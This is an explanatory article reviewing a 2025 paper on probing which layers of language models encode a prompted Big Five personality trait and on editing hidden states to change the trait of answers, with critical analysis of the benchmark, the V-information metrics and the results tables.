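# Tianjie Ju and colleagues on probing and editing the response personality of language models

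## What the paper asks and what it builds on

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. The same model can write in many styles, and a user can pick one by adding an instruction, such as to answer as an extravert. Most research on the personality of language models examines the finished text, but Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) look inside the model in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*. They ask at which stages of the computation an observer can identify the assigned personality, and whether altering those stages changes the personality of the answer.

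In one example, the researchers told LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to be extraverted and asked for its opinion of Murano, the glassmaking island near Venice. Without interference, the model praised the island's "vibrant energy". When the researchers altered the model's internal states as it wrote, it responded to the same prompt with an answer full of sighs and shudders, calling Murano "the epitome of Venetian anxiety".

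Tianjie Ju and Zhenyu Shao share first authorship of the paper. Ju is a doctoral student in computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, advised by Gongshen Liu and Zhuosheng Zhang. On a personal page, Ju lists research interests in large language models, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and multi-agent systems for social simulation. The page also lists a visit to the National University of Singapore from October 2024 to October 2025, under Mong-Li Lee and Wynne Hsu. All four supervisors are among the paper's ten authors.

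### Models, traits and text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, about 28 to 32 of them in the models that Ju's team studied. Each layer revises the list using information from earlier tokens, and the revised list is the token's hidden state at that layer. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. Hidden states exist only while the model runs, so an edit to them has to be repeated for every answer. An edit to the weights, the numbers that training has fixed and that determine what every layer does, persists because the weights stay the same from one run to the next.

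Ju's team also compares base models with instruction-tuned models. A base model has learned only to continue text from a very large collection of documents. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests and suitable replies, which makes it much better at following instructions. Developers often release both, so researchers can check what the further training adds.

The personality labels come from the Big Five, a psychological scheme for which the paper cites Lewis Goldberg's 1990 work. Its five broad traits are neuroticism (a tendency to worry, anger and low mood), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation), openness to experience, and conscientiousness. Psychologists treat each trait as a scale and place every person on all five, so someone can be both outgoing and anxious. Ju's team uses three of the traits as mutually exclusive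 labels. Each prompt names one trait, and each answer is classed as neurotic, extraverted or agreeable. This makes the experiments tractable, but the results cover switches between three styles rather than the graded profile a psychologist would draw up.

"Response personality", the term in the paper's title, means the personality a reader sees in an answer. An anxious answer gives no evidence that anything in the model is anxious. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), who built the test data for this research, wrote in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* that they "do not know" whether language models have consciousness or personality, and described their task as simulating changes in behavior.

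The wording of Ju's paper changed in the same direction. In the first version, dated 14 April 2025 and headed "Working in Progress", models "encode" personality in their layers. In the July 2025 revision, they "simulate" it. "Simulate" is safer because "encode" can suggest a stored character that the model brings to every conversation, while the experiments concern a trait that the prompt has just assigned.

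### The PersonalityEdit benchmark

Both halves of Ju's paper rely on PersonalityEdit, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring method) built by Mao and colleagues. They observed that people reveal their personality in their opinions, so every item asks for an opinion on a topic, such as a town, a band, an actor or a football club. The topics came from a pool of 15,989 names in an earlier dataset on editing the sentiment of chatbots. Mao and colleagues kept those with more than 5,000 Wikipedia views, on the grounds that language models write better about well-known subjects. They then sampled 2,000 topics and split them into 1,600 for training, 200 for development and 200 for testing.

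They chose the three traits that were easiest to tell apart. In a pilot on 30 topics, they generated opinions for all five traits and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate each text against the adjectives that describe each trait. Texts meant to show the other four traits often scored high on conscientiousness too, sometimes higher than on the intended trait, so the team dropped conscientiousness. Extraversion and neuroticism stood out clearly. Openness and agreeableness overlapped, and after reading dozens of cases the team kept agreeableness as the more distinctive. This is a sensible choice for a benchmark, but it means that a classifier that separates the three traits almost perfectly, from text or from hidden states, does so on traits chosen because they are easy to tell apart.

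GPT-4 wrote the reference answers. The prompts named a facet, a narrower component of a trait, such as excitement-seeking for extraversion or depression for neuroticism, so that the answers would not be merely cheerful or gloomy. An answer about the French town of Arras, written for the depression facet, included the remark that "sometimes even beautiful places don't manage to bring happiness". Graduate students in the laboratory first checked the answers for 200 topics by hand. The team then trained a text classifier on 1,620 of the checked answers. The classifier labeled 95.5% of another 180 correctly, and the team used it to filter the rest. A second round of manual checks covered some of the remaining answers.

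Ju and colleagues took over two of the benchmark's scores. The success rate is the share of edited answers that a trained classifier assigns to the target trait:

success rate = (edited answers classified as the target trait) ÷ (all edited answers)

The classifier here is a second one that Mao's team trained on the finished benchmark. It reached 97.75% accuracy on the benchmark's test answers. It assigns one of only three labels to every answer, even a bland one or one that is both cheerful and nervous, so random labeling would score about 33%.

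The other measure is the adjective score change, which the papers abbreviate as PAE. GPT-4 reads an answer and rates from 1 to 5 how accurately it matches a list of adjectives for the target trait ("tense, nervous, anxious" and so on for neuroticism). The score is the average difference that the edit makes:

adjective score change = average of (rating after the edit − rating before the edit)

It ranges from −4 to +4, and zero means that the edit did not change the rating. Unlike the success rate, it accounts for the starting point, so an answer that already sounded extraverted scores near zero for staying that way.

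Mao and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments by having people rate 30 pairs of answers on the same scale. GPT-4's average rose from 3.20 before editing to 3.83 after it, a change of 0.63, while the human average rose from 3.00 to 4.17, a change of 1.17. Mao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 comes close to human scoring, but on their own figures its average rose little more than half as much as the human one. They noticed that GPT-4 tends to give the middle rating of 3 even to answers with an obvious tone, which explains the gap. The adjective score change is thus better for comparing methods than for judging how large an effect a reader would perceive. The agreeableness list also mistakenly includes "dishonest" next to "honest", and Ju's team reused the list unchanged.

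### Two earlier ways to edit a model

Ju's team compares its method with IKE and MEND, two older methods designed to correct facts in language models, such as the name of a president. Mao's team adapted both to personality.

IKE, short for In-Context Knowledge Editing, works through the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The original version puts three kinds of worked examples before the question: some state the new fact, some show related questions whose answers should change with it, and some show unrelated questions whose answers should stay the same. In the personality version, the prompt begins with an instruction to show the target trait on one topic and keep the usual manner on others. Examples follow, each with a trait, a topic, a question and a suitable answer, and the real question comes last. To choose the examples, Ju's team used a small program that compares sentences by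 meaning and retrieved the 16 closest.

MEND (Model Editor Networks using Gradient Decomposition) changes the model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each weight that would make a desired answer more probable. MEND adds a small editor network that takes this gradient in compressed form and turns it into a more local adjustment, so a single question and answer can be enough for an edit. The editor network must be trained beforehand. Ju's team trained it for 100,000 steps and, following the benchmark's defaults, restricted its edits to weights in the last three layers.

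Mao and colleagues found neither method satisfactory. On Llama 2 7B Chat, an instruction-tuned model, 72.0% of answers showed the target trait with IKE, compared with 68.5% with a plain instruction without the worked examples, so the examples added little. MEND reached 29.8%, which is below chance, even after the researchers discarded incoherent answers. Some of its output was gibberish, such as an edited model's opinion of the rock band Ratt, which began "Ronon D? R?on?". On GPT-J, an older base model, all three approaches scored between 34.5% and 39.3%.

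Both teams score the generated text because an edit can raise the probability of a reference answer and still damage the model's own writing. Earlier work on editing often measured success by that probability. By that measure, MEND did slightly better than IKE on Llama 2 7B Chat, even though its actual answers were far worse.

These figures also provide a reference point for the comparison in Ju's paper, where the task is harder. Mao's team edited models that had no assigned personality, whereas Ju's team prompts a model to show one trait while trying to edit it toward another. IKE's instruction therefore has to override another instruction of the same kind.

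### The gap, and the 2024 study behind the method

Ju and colleagues justify their new approach by pointing to the limits of earlier studies, which inferred personality from what a model wrote in questionnaires, interviews or stories. Such writing can show that a model displays a trait, but not where in the computation the trait takes shape. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models with Internal Activations*, Ma, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026) report that questionnaire results are also highly sensitive to small changes in prompt wording, and they too turn to internal states for a steadier measure.

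Ju's team objects to controlling personality with prompts because prompts lose their effect in long contexts, but they cite no evidence for this and cannot test it with experiments that ask one short question at a time. The claim is plausible, and it matters for a chatbot that should keep the same manner over hours of conversation. Editing the weights requires many example answers in the desired personality and may interfere with the model's other abilities. In 2026, Hwang, Kim and colleagues still made much the same criticisms in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, saying that prompts lack robustness and fine-tuning requires too much data.

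Ju's method doesn't need example answers. The prompt names a trait, and that name is the label for the hidden states the prompt produces. A simple classifier for each layer, called a probe, learns to predict the label from the hidden state, and the same probes later guide the edits. Scoring still requires GPT-4's reference answers, because the text classifier was trained on them.

The reading half of this procedure comes almost unchanged from an earlier paper by Ju, Sun and colleagues, *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024), which studied what happens inside a model when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. They took 50 well-known facts and had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting each fact and 100 supporting a false alternative. For example, one set correctly described Mike Flanagan as a film director, and the other described him as a graphic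 designer. With the false passages in the prompt, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 79.8% to 4.8%.

The team then trained a linear probe at each layer to tell from the hidden states which kind of passage the model had received. They scored the probes by V-information, which measures how much seeing the hidden state improves a probe's predictions, because accuracy was often near its maximum at many layers and hid the differences between them. Probes on the upper layers generally distinguished true from false passages better than those on the lower layers. In the lower layers, the distinction appeared mainly at the question's key words, such as "Flanagan" and "occupation". In higher layers, it also appeared at the other words.

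A second experiment used invented passwords, which no model could have seen in training. When the researchers placed a single irrelevant passage after the one with the password, the average probe score at layers 35 to 39 of the largest model, Llama 2 70B Chat, dropped from 1.08 to −0.11, making the probes there useless. Yet the model still gave the right password almost every time, and probe scores recovered in later layers. Ju and colleagues interpret the drop as interference from the irrelevant text. It also illustrates how a probe trained on a particular token and layer can miss information that is present and in use elsewhere in a model. A probe may also find information that the model never uses. In the 2024 study, the researchers only read hidden states, so they could not tell which of these applied. In the 2025 paper, they also alter the hidden states, which lets them test directly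 whether the directions that the probes find influence the answer.

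## Reading personality from the model's layers

Ju and colleagues first ask a model the same question under three instructions. Each prompt opens with "You are an AI assistant with the personality of", followed by "neuroticism", "extraversion" or "agreeableness". In a second sentence they tell the model to answer every query "in a manner consistent with this personality", and they end by asking for its opinion of a topic from PersonalityEdit. The three prompts about the town of Arras, for example, differ only in the personality word, which is the label that the probes have to predict.

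The benchmark's 1,600 training topics yield 4,800 prompts. The team trained the probes on 70% of these (3,360 prompts) and tested them on the other 30% (1,440), keeping the benchmark's own test topics for the editing experiments. At every layer, they recorded one hidden state per prompt and trained a separate linear probe on these states. For each of the three traits, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, using learned weights, and then converts the three sums into probabilities. The team used simple probes so that the results would reflect how the model organizes the information rather than a more complex classifier's ability to extract it.

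The April 2025 version of the paper is inconsistent about which token the hidden state comes from. The main text says the final output token, but a figure caption and the appendix say the last input token. At the last input token, the model has processed only the instruction and the question, whereas by the final output token it has generated a whole answer in an anxious or cheerful style, which a probe could pick up from the words themselves. The team probably used the last input token, because the appendix gives it alongside the exact prompts.

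The main text and the results table also differ in which models they list. Each has 11, but the text includes two versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B where the table has GPT-J 6B and ChatGLM 3 6B.

### What V-information measures

As in their 2024 study, Ju's team scores the probes by V-information. Xu and colleagues introduced this measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) because standard information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. An encrypted message, for example, may contain an opponent's plans in full, yet it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. V-information counts only what a chosen family of predictors, V, can use. In Ju's experiments, V is the family of linear probes. The definition is:

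V-information = H(label) − H(label | hidden state)

Each H is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the best probe in the family assigns to the correct label. The probe has no information in the first term, which Ju's team approximates by feeding it a list of zeros, and it receives the hidden state in the second.

With three equally common labels, an uninformed probe can do no better than give each a probability of one third. Using natural logarithms, the first term is −ln(1/3) = 1.0986. If the hidden state lets the probe give the right label a probability of 0.8 every time, the second term is −ln(0.8) = 0.2231, and the V-information is 0.8755. A perfect probe reduces the second term to zero, so the maximum V-information is 1.0986.

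The formula in the paper uses base-2 logarithms, which would give a ceiling of 1.585 bits. However, the published scores for several models level off at almost exactly 1.0986, the ceiling in nats, so the team must have used natural logarithms. If the scores were in bits, the best probes would have reached only 69% of the ceiling. Some other papers, such as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), do report bits, so figures need to be converted before they are compared across papers (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Two of the scores, 1.0999 and 1.0987, are slightly above the ceiling. The list of zeros may explain this, because the first term comes out a little too large if the uninformed probe's guesses are not exactly one third each.

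Because the first term is fixed, a score V in nats converts directly into a probability:

typical probability of the correct label = e^V ÷ 3

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which a few confident mistakes can lower sharply, so it is not the same as accuracy. For LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, the average score of 0.4174 in layers 0 to 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.51 for the right label, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The probability rises to 0.80 in layers 4 to 7, where the score is 0.8813, and to 0.95 in layers 8 to 11. From layer 12 onward, the probes give the right label a probability close to 1.

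### Which layers, and what instruction tuning adds

Ju and colleagues report V-information averaged over blocks of four layers. The table below gives these averages as percentages of the ceiling, 1.0986, for the first five blocks and the last one. The last block is layers 24 to 27 in GPT-J, ChatGLM and Qwen, and layers 28 to 31 in most models.

| Model | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–19 | Last four |
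|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.0% | 80.2% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.1% | 100.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Base | 36.9% | 83.4% | 91.3% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 41.2% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Base | 30.3% | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 25.7% | 63.4% | 93.6% | 97.5% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| GPT-J 6B | 22.7% | 81.4% | 85.9% | 93.4% | 95.6% | 97.2% |
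| ChatGLM 3 6B | 43.3% | 86.7% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 51.5% | 84.7% | 94.9% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | 45.8% | 88.9% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
| InternLM 7B Chat | 28.8% | 83.6% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| InternLM 7B Base | 31.5% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 98.6% |

The team concludes that models encode personality mainly in their middle and upper layers. Scores are highest there, but most of the rise comes earlier. Ten of the eleven models already reach 79% to 89% of the ceiling in layers 4 to 7, which fall within the first quarter of a 32-layer model. Vicuna reaches only 63%. The team places the rapid rise at about layers 5 to 12 and calls these the middle layers, although most of them are in the first third. It would be more accurate to conclude that the assigned trait becomes readable in the lower layers and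 stays readable to the end.

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found the same early rise but presented it as a contrast with Ju's result. They gave seven instruction-tuned models the 60 short statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked which Big Five trait each statement described. Linear probes identified the trait well from about 20% of the way through the layers to the last one. Harada and Hamada attribute the contrast to the task, since a model may recognize a trait in a statement at an earlier layer than it prepares to express one in an answer. They may be right, but the two results differ less than they suppose, because 20% of the way through a 32-layer model is about layer 6, where Ju's probes are already close to 80% of their ceiling.

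Cintas and colleagues, in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025), report the strongest separation between personas in the final third of the layers. They looked at principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. A probe can use any direction, even one that accounts for a tiny share of the variation. A trait could therefore be easy for a probe to read in layer 8 but become a major source of variation only in layer 28, in which case the two methods would point to different layers of the same model.

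Ju and colleagues also claim that instruction tuning improves V-information by 1% to 3% in the middle and upper layers of most models. The two Llama pairs roughly fit this claim. From layer 12 onward, the tuned versions score 0.7% to 1.8% higher than the base versions, which at most raises the typical probability from about 0.98 to almost 1. Qwen doesn't fit as well. Its tuned version scores 18% higher in layers 12 to 15 (a probability of 0.98 against 0.83), but the gap shrinks to 2% by the last block. InternLM's chat version scores 7% higher than its base model in layers 12 to 15 but 3% lower by the end. Vicuna, which was trained from the Llama 2 base model on conversations, scores no better than that model in most of the upper blocks. In layers 4 to 7, the base version scores higher in all four pairs, as the team notes for most of them.

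Ju's team suggests that instruction tuning makes models better at matching their responses to a personality prompt. But the table gives no range over repeated runs, and with scores this close to the maximum, a 1% difference could also come from how the probes were trained. The evidence for an effect of tuning is therefore weak, except in the middle layers of Qwen.

### A trait or a trait word?

The three prompts for each topic differ only in the trait word, and any model that keeps track of its prompt should preserve some trace of that word. A probe can therefore get a perfect score by detecting which word the prompt contained. That would be a much weaker finding than detecting a disposition, an internal state that leads the model to write anxiously or warmly however the request is phrased.

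The shape of the curves fits this simpler explanation. The trait word is near the start of the prompt, while the probe reads the hidden state at the end. The word can influence that position only through attention, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones within a layer. Ju and colleagues gave the same explanation in 2024 for how information spreads from a question's key words to its other words. The steep rise in the first dozen layers may therefore show the trait word's influence reaching the last token rather than a personality forming there.

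Results for GPT-J also call for caution, because they suggest that a probe can read the requested trait almost perfectly from a model that hardly expresses it. When Mao and colleagues asked this older base model for a trait with a plain instruction, its answers showed the trait only slightly more often than chance. Yet Ju and colleagues' probing score for the model's last four layers corresponds to a typical probability of 0.97 on the correct trait. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different prompts.

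Researchers have long worried about probes that succeed for uninteresting reasons. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check, which they tried on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model. They built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

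selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one extra layer of its own tagged 97.3% correctly but scored 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5. Hewitt and Liang also found that accuracy can mislead when researchers compare layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better tagging than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because probes can identify individual words more easily in the first layer.

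Ju and colleagues cite this work in support of their linear probes, and they adopt V-information partly to offset the probe's capacity to fit data. But V-information subtracts only what a probe could predict with no input, so it doesn't correct for a probe that detects the trait word.

Hewitt and Liang's control task would not help here either. Only three words distinguish the prompts, and giving those words random labels would only rename the three classes or merge some of them. A probe would do at least as well on the control task as on the real one, leaving no selectivity.

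Another common control shuffles the labels across examples, so that they no longer depend on any word. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at the baseline in all three tasks, while probes trained on the real labels reached nearly 100% in two tasks and at least 94% in the third. Ju's probes would very probably pass such a test, since nothing in an unseen prompt predicts a shuffled label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, treats a large gap between accuracy on real and random labels as a sign that the hidden states encode the property being probed. For Ju's probes, the gap would show only that the hidden states encode something that varies with the label, which could be just the trait word.

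*Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed a further difficulty with control tasks. A method that had looked highly selective by other measures scored 74.48% on a control task that gave each word a random tag. The researchers therefore questioned the assumption that hidden states cannot contain the answers to a random task. If each answer depends on which word is present, and the hidden state identifies the word, the probe is detecting real information. Ju's probes may also be detecting real information that falls short of a personality.

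A more direct test would train probes on prompts containing the word "neuroticism" and then try them on prompts that describe a worrier without naming the trait. If the probes still classified those prompts correctly, they would have to rely on more than the word itself. Later research on the Big Five has replaced trait words with descriptions of characters.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

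Even if the probes had found more than a word, the model might not use what they found. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed a test for this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They train a linear classifier to find a property in the hidden states, delete the directions it relies on, and repeat until no linear classifier can recover the property. Then they check whether the model's predictions change. Their experiments on BERT, another early language model, showed that a high probing score did not imply that the model used the property to predict words.

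The same could easily be true of the trait label. As a model writes its answer, it can attend to every earlier token, including the trait word. It could follow the instruction by using that word directly, and the trait information the probe finds at the end of the prompt could be redundant.

Ju's team responds by intervening on the hidden states, though they add a trait rather than deleting one as amnesic probing does. If pushing the hidden states across the probes' boundaries changes the model's answer, the directions the probes found have a causal effect on its output.

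A successful edit doesn't show that the unedited model uses those directions when it follows the prompt, because changing the hidden states could alter the style even if the model normally produces the trait in another way. It also doesn't resolve the objection about the trait word. Moving a hidden state from "extraversion" toward "neuroticism" might work much like swapping those words in the prompt, and either change would make the answer anxious. The edit gives little evidence about where personality is located, because the team applies it at every layer.

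Editing a model also changes a probe's prediction more easily than it changes the model's output. When Harada and Hamada raised or lowered the activity of trait-related neurons, the probes switched to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits. The trait names that the model generated shifted by roughly 50% at best, and sometimes toward an untargeted trait. An edit can therefore move a hidden state to the intended side of a probe's boundary without producing the intended answer, so its success can be judged only from the generated text.

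## Changing the personality while the model writes

To change the personality of an answer, Ju and colleagues treat each probe as a boundary between traits and move hidden states across it. They do this for every token of the answer, at every layer where the probe doesn't already detect the target trait.

### How the edit works

The model first processes the prompt normally. Editing starts at the end of the question, just before the first word of the answer, and repeats four steps for each new token:

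1. The model computes the latest token's hidden state at every layer.
2. At each layer, the probe scores the hidden state for all three traits. If the target trait has the highest score, the state stays as it is.
3. If another trait has the highest score, the procedure shifts the state along the probe's weights for the target trait until the target's score reaches a preset value.
4. The model uses the edited states to pick the next token.

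The probe's score for the target trait is the weighted sum w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is the probe's list of weights for that trait, and b is a constant. The preset value is the logit of a chosen probability p:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A yes-or-no classifier with this score would give the trait a probability of p. The shift follows from a formula that Ju's team took from a 2024 paper by Zhihao Xu and colleagues:

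shift = w × (logit(p) − b − w·h) ÷ |w|²

The last term, |w|², is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, h = (1, −1), and the probe had w = (3, 4) and b = −2. The target's score is 3 − 4 − 2 = −3. For a probability of 0.9, the logit is ln 9, or about 2.20, so the score must rise by 5.20. The squared weights add up to 25, so the shift is (3, 4) × 5.20 ÷ 25, or about (0.62, 0.83). The new state is about (1.62, −0.17), and its score is 2.20. No shorter shift would reach that score, because the state moves in the direction of w.

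The size of the shift therefore depends on how far the state is from the desired score. Most other methods of this kind add the same vector at every token, multiplied by a strength that the researchers tuned beforehand.

The procedure does not change the hidden states of the earlier prompt tokens, so an instruction to be neurotic, for example, keeps pulling the answer back toward that trait. The effect of a single edit at the start might fade, which is a good reason to repeat the edit at every token.

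### Gaps in the procedure

The formula treats the target trait as a yes-or-no question, but the probe chooses among three traits. In the worked example, the edit raises the target's score to 2.20. If another trait then scored 3 and the remaining one 0, the target's probability would be only about 30%, and the probe would still give the other trait a higher probability. The formula can also lower the target's score when it should raise it. If the target scored 3 and another trait 4, the procedure would still make the edit and reduce the target's score to 2.20. Calculating the shift from the gap between the target's score and the highest score among the other traits would largely avoid both problems.

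The team probably trained the probes only on states from the last token of the prompt. The first edit happens at that position, but all later edits apply to tokens in the middle of an answer, where the probes were not trained. The results suggest that the probes still work well enough there to be useful, though nobody knows how often they misclassify a state.

The published algorithm is also unclear about whether later layers are recomputed after an edit to an early one. As written, the model computes all the layers, and then the procedure adjusts them one by one. If the later layers aren't recomputed, an edit at layer 5 can't influence the next token, which is chosen directly from the last layer. Elsewhere, Ju and colleagues describe a gradual change that starts in the lower layers and reaches the output, which suggests that each edited state does feed into the next layer.

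In that case, the upper probes have to classify states that earlier edits have already altered. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that this can seriously impair steering. They steered Llama 3 8B Instruct toward higher extraversion, higher neuroticism and lower agreeableness at once, using a separate probe at a different layer for each trait. When they trained the probes only on unaltered states, the neuroticism rating rose only from 2.88 to 3.10 on a five-point scale, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, nearly tripled from 9.95 to 27.16. When they trained each later probe on states that the earlier ones had already shifted, neuroticism reached 4.1 and perplexity rose only to 14.54.

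Ju's edits are less prone to this problem because they all target the same trait, and an early edit may leave later probes with nothing to correct. But if a probe misclassifies a state that an earlier edit has altered, it could trigger an unnecessary edit or miss a needed one.

### Six changes of trait in three models

Ju and colleagues tested the method on six combinations in which the prompt asked for one trait and the edit aimed at another. They compared it with IKE, which adds examples to the prompt, and MEND, which changes the model's weights. The table gives each success rate in percent, with the change in adjective score in brackets. N stands for neuroticism, E for extraversion and A for agreeableness, so "N→A" means that the prompt asked for neuroticism and the edit aimed at agreeableness.

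| Change | Model | Ju's method | IKE | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N→A | LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.33 (1.35) | 10.00 (0.50) | 1.67 (−0.10) |
| N→A | Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.67 (1.28) | 6.67 (1.05) | 0.00 (−0.13) |
| N→A | LLaMA 3.1 8B Base | 3.13 (1.97) | 13.33 (−0.21) | 0.00 (−0.86) |
| N→E | LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.06 (3.64) | 55.22 (0.09) | 7.46 (−0.09) |
| N→E | Llama 2 7B Chat | 71.64 (2.96) | 74.36 (2.45) | 96.97 (0.00) |
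| N→E | LLaMA 3.1 8B Base | 78.79 (3.70) | 89.55 (−0.04) | 92.54 (−0.04) |
| A→N | LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 78.08 (3.15) | 0.00 (0.00) | 1.37 (−0.16) |
| A→N | Llama 2 7B Chat | 45.21 (1.56) | 1.37 (−0.08) | 0.00 (0.06) |
| A→N | LLaMA 3.1 8B Base | 48.57 (1.80) | 0.00 (−0.05) | 0.00 (0.07) |
| A→E | LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 100.00 (0.76) | 0.00 (0.07) | 71.64 (−0.81) |
| A→E | Llama 2 7B Chat | 94.03 (0.15) | 92.54 (0.25) | 93.94 (−0.52) |
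| A→E | LLaMA 3.1 8B Base | 87.88 (2.61) | 88.06 (0.12) | 86.78 (0.01) |
| E→N | LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.89 (3.15) | 0.00 (0.24) | 0.00 (0.05) |
| E→N | Llama 2 7B Chat | 27.40 (1.44) | 0.00 (0.13) | 0.00 (−0.23) |
| E→N | LLaMA 3.1 8B Base | 25.71 (2.09) | 0.00 (0.05) | 0.00 (−0.25) |
| E→A | LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 35.00 (0.37) | 0.00 (0.47) | 0.00 (−0.13) |
| E→A | Llama 2 7B Chat | 25.00 (0.35) | 8.33 (0.18) | 0.00 (−0.56) |
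| E→A | LLaMA 3.1 8B Base | 21.88 (1.03) | 5.00 (−0.33) | 1.33 (−0.56) |
| Average | LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.73 (2.07) | 10.87 (0.23) | 13.69 (−0.21) |
| Average | Llama 2 7B Chat | 44.16 (1.29) | 30.59 (0.66) | 31.82 (−0.23) |
| Average | LLaMA 3.1 8B Base | 44.33 (2.20) | 32.66 (−0.08) | 30.28 (−0.27) |

The edits work best on LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct. Four of the six changes succeed at least 78% of the time, and three of those also raise the adjective score by more than 3 points out of a possible 4. The change from neuroticism to extraversion almost completely reverses the style. It raises the score by 3.64, so the average rating must have been at most 1.36 before the edit and at least 4.64 after it.

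The method's average scores are much higher than those of IKE and MEND. Ju's team calls this advantage consistent, but it doesn't hold for every combination. IKE has a higher success rate at changing neuroticism to agreeableness in all three models. On Llama 2 7B Chat and the LLaMA 3.1 base model, both older methods do better than the team's at changing neuroticism to extraversion. The team also writes that only its own method performs well at changing agreeableness to extraversion, but all three methods score between 87% and 94% on those two models.

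The adjective scores favor the new method more clearly, putting it ahead of MEND in all 18 comparisons and IKE in 16. The instruction-tuned LLaMA has a far higher editing success rate than its base version, but the base version changes slightly more by adjective score.

These percentages seem to be based on few answers. Ju's team mentions 1,200 test samples, which would mean 200 per combination. But nearly all the percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 60 when the target is agreeableness, 67 when it is extraversion and 73 when it is neuroticism. These totals add up to the benchmark's 200 test topics, so the team appears to have given each topic a single target trait. For the new method on the base model, the percentages fit only totals of 32, 33 and 35 answers, which add up to 100.

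These counts are inferred from the decimals, and a few cells don't fit. At least one of those cells looks like a misprint. IKE's 74.36% on Llama 2 7B Chat is impossible with 67 answers, but 74.63% is possible and produces the published average.

With about 67 answers, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. With 33 answers, the margin is about 17 points. The gap between 78% and 3% is far too large to be due to chance. But IKE's lead on the change from neuroticism to agreeableness is three or four answers on each of the two instruction-tuned models.

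### The answers about Murano

The paper gives full answers about Murano for all six combinations, which help to explain the numbers. When prompted for neuroticism, LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct writes anxiously about crowds and includes the question "what if I'm wrong?" After the edit toward extraversion, its answer begins "OH MY GOSH, MURANO IS LIKE, THE MOST FABULOUS PLACE ON EARTH". When the model is prompted for agreeableness and edited toward neuroticism, its answer expresses worry that the glass might shatter "if you look at it wrong".

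The edit from neuroticism to agreeableness produces a mixture of the two. The edited answer calls Murano "a lovely place" and praises the glassmakers' efforts to protect the environment, but it still includes stammering and nervous smiles. A reader would find it warmer than the original, but a classifier that must choose one label could easily call it neurotic. This would explain why the edit raises the agreeableness rating by 1.35 points on average but succeeds in only 3.33% of cases.

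The agreeable and extraverted answers are hard to tell apart even before editing. In one, the model writes "I just adore this enchanting island", and in the other, "I just adore the vibrant energy of this place". In both, it then praises the sense of community and urges the reader to visit. An edit from one style to the other can therefore have a perfect success rate while raising the adjective score by only 0.76. In the opposite direction, the edited answer is calmer but reads like a travel brochure, and it is debatable whether the edit added agreeableness or only removed excitement.

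### What the two scores miss

MEND's results raise doubts about the success rate as a measure. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 96.97% of its answers count as successful changes from neuroticism to extraversion, although the adjective score doesn't change. From agreeableness to extraversion, the success rate is 93.94%, even though GPT-4 rates the answers as less extraverted than before. For the other four combinations, MEND's success rate is zero. The classifier probably labels almost every answer from this edited model as extraverted, whatever the target.

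A classifier that always answered "extraversion" would score 100% on two of the six combinations and 0% on the rest, for an average of 33.3%. Both older methods average between 30% and 33% on Llama 2 7B Chat and the LLaMA 3.1 base model. The new method's 44% on those models is about 11 percentage points above the 33.3% baseline. Its advantage comes from changing the personality to neuroticism and from extraversion to agreeableness, where the older methods score at most 8.33%.

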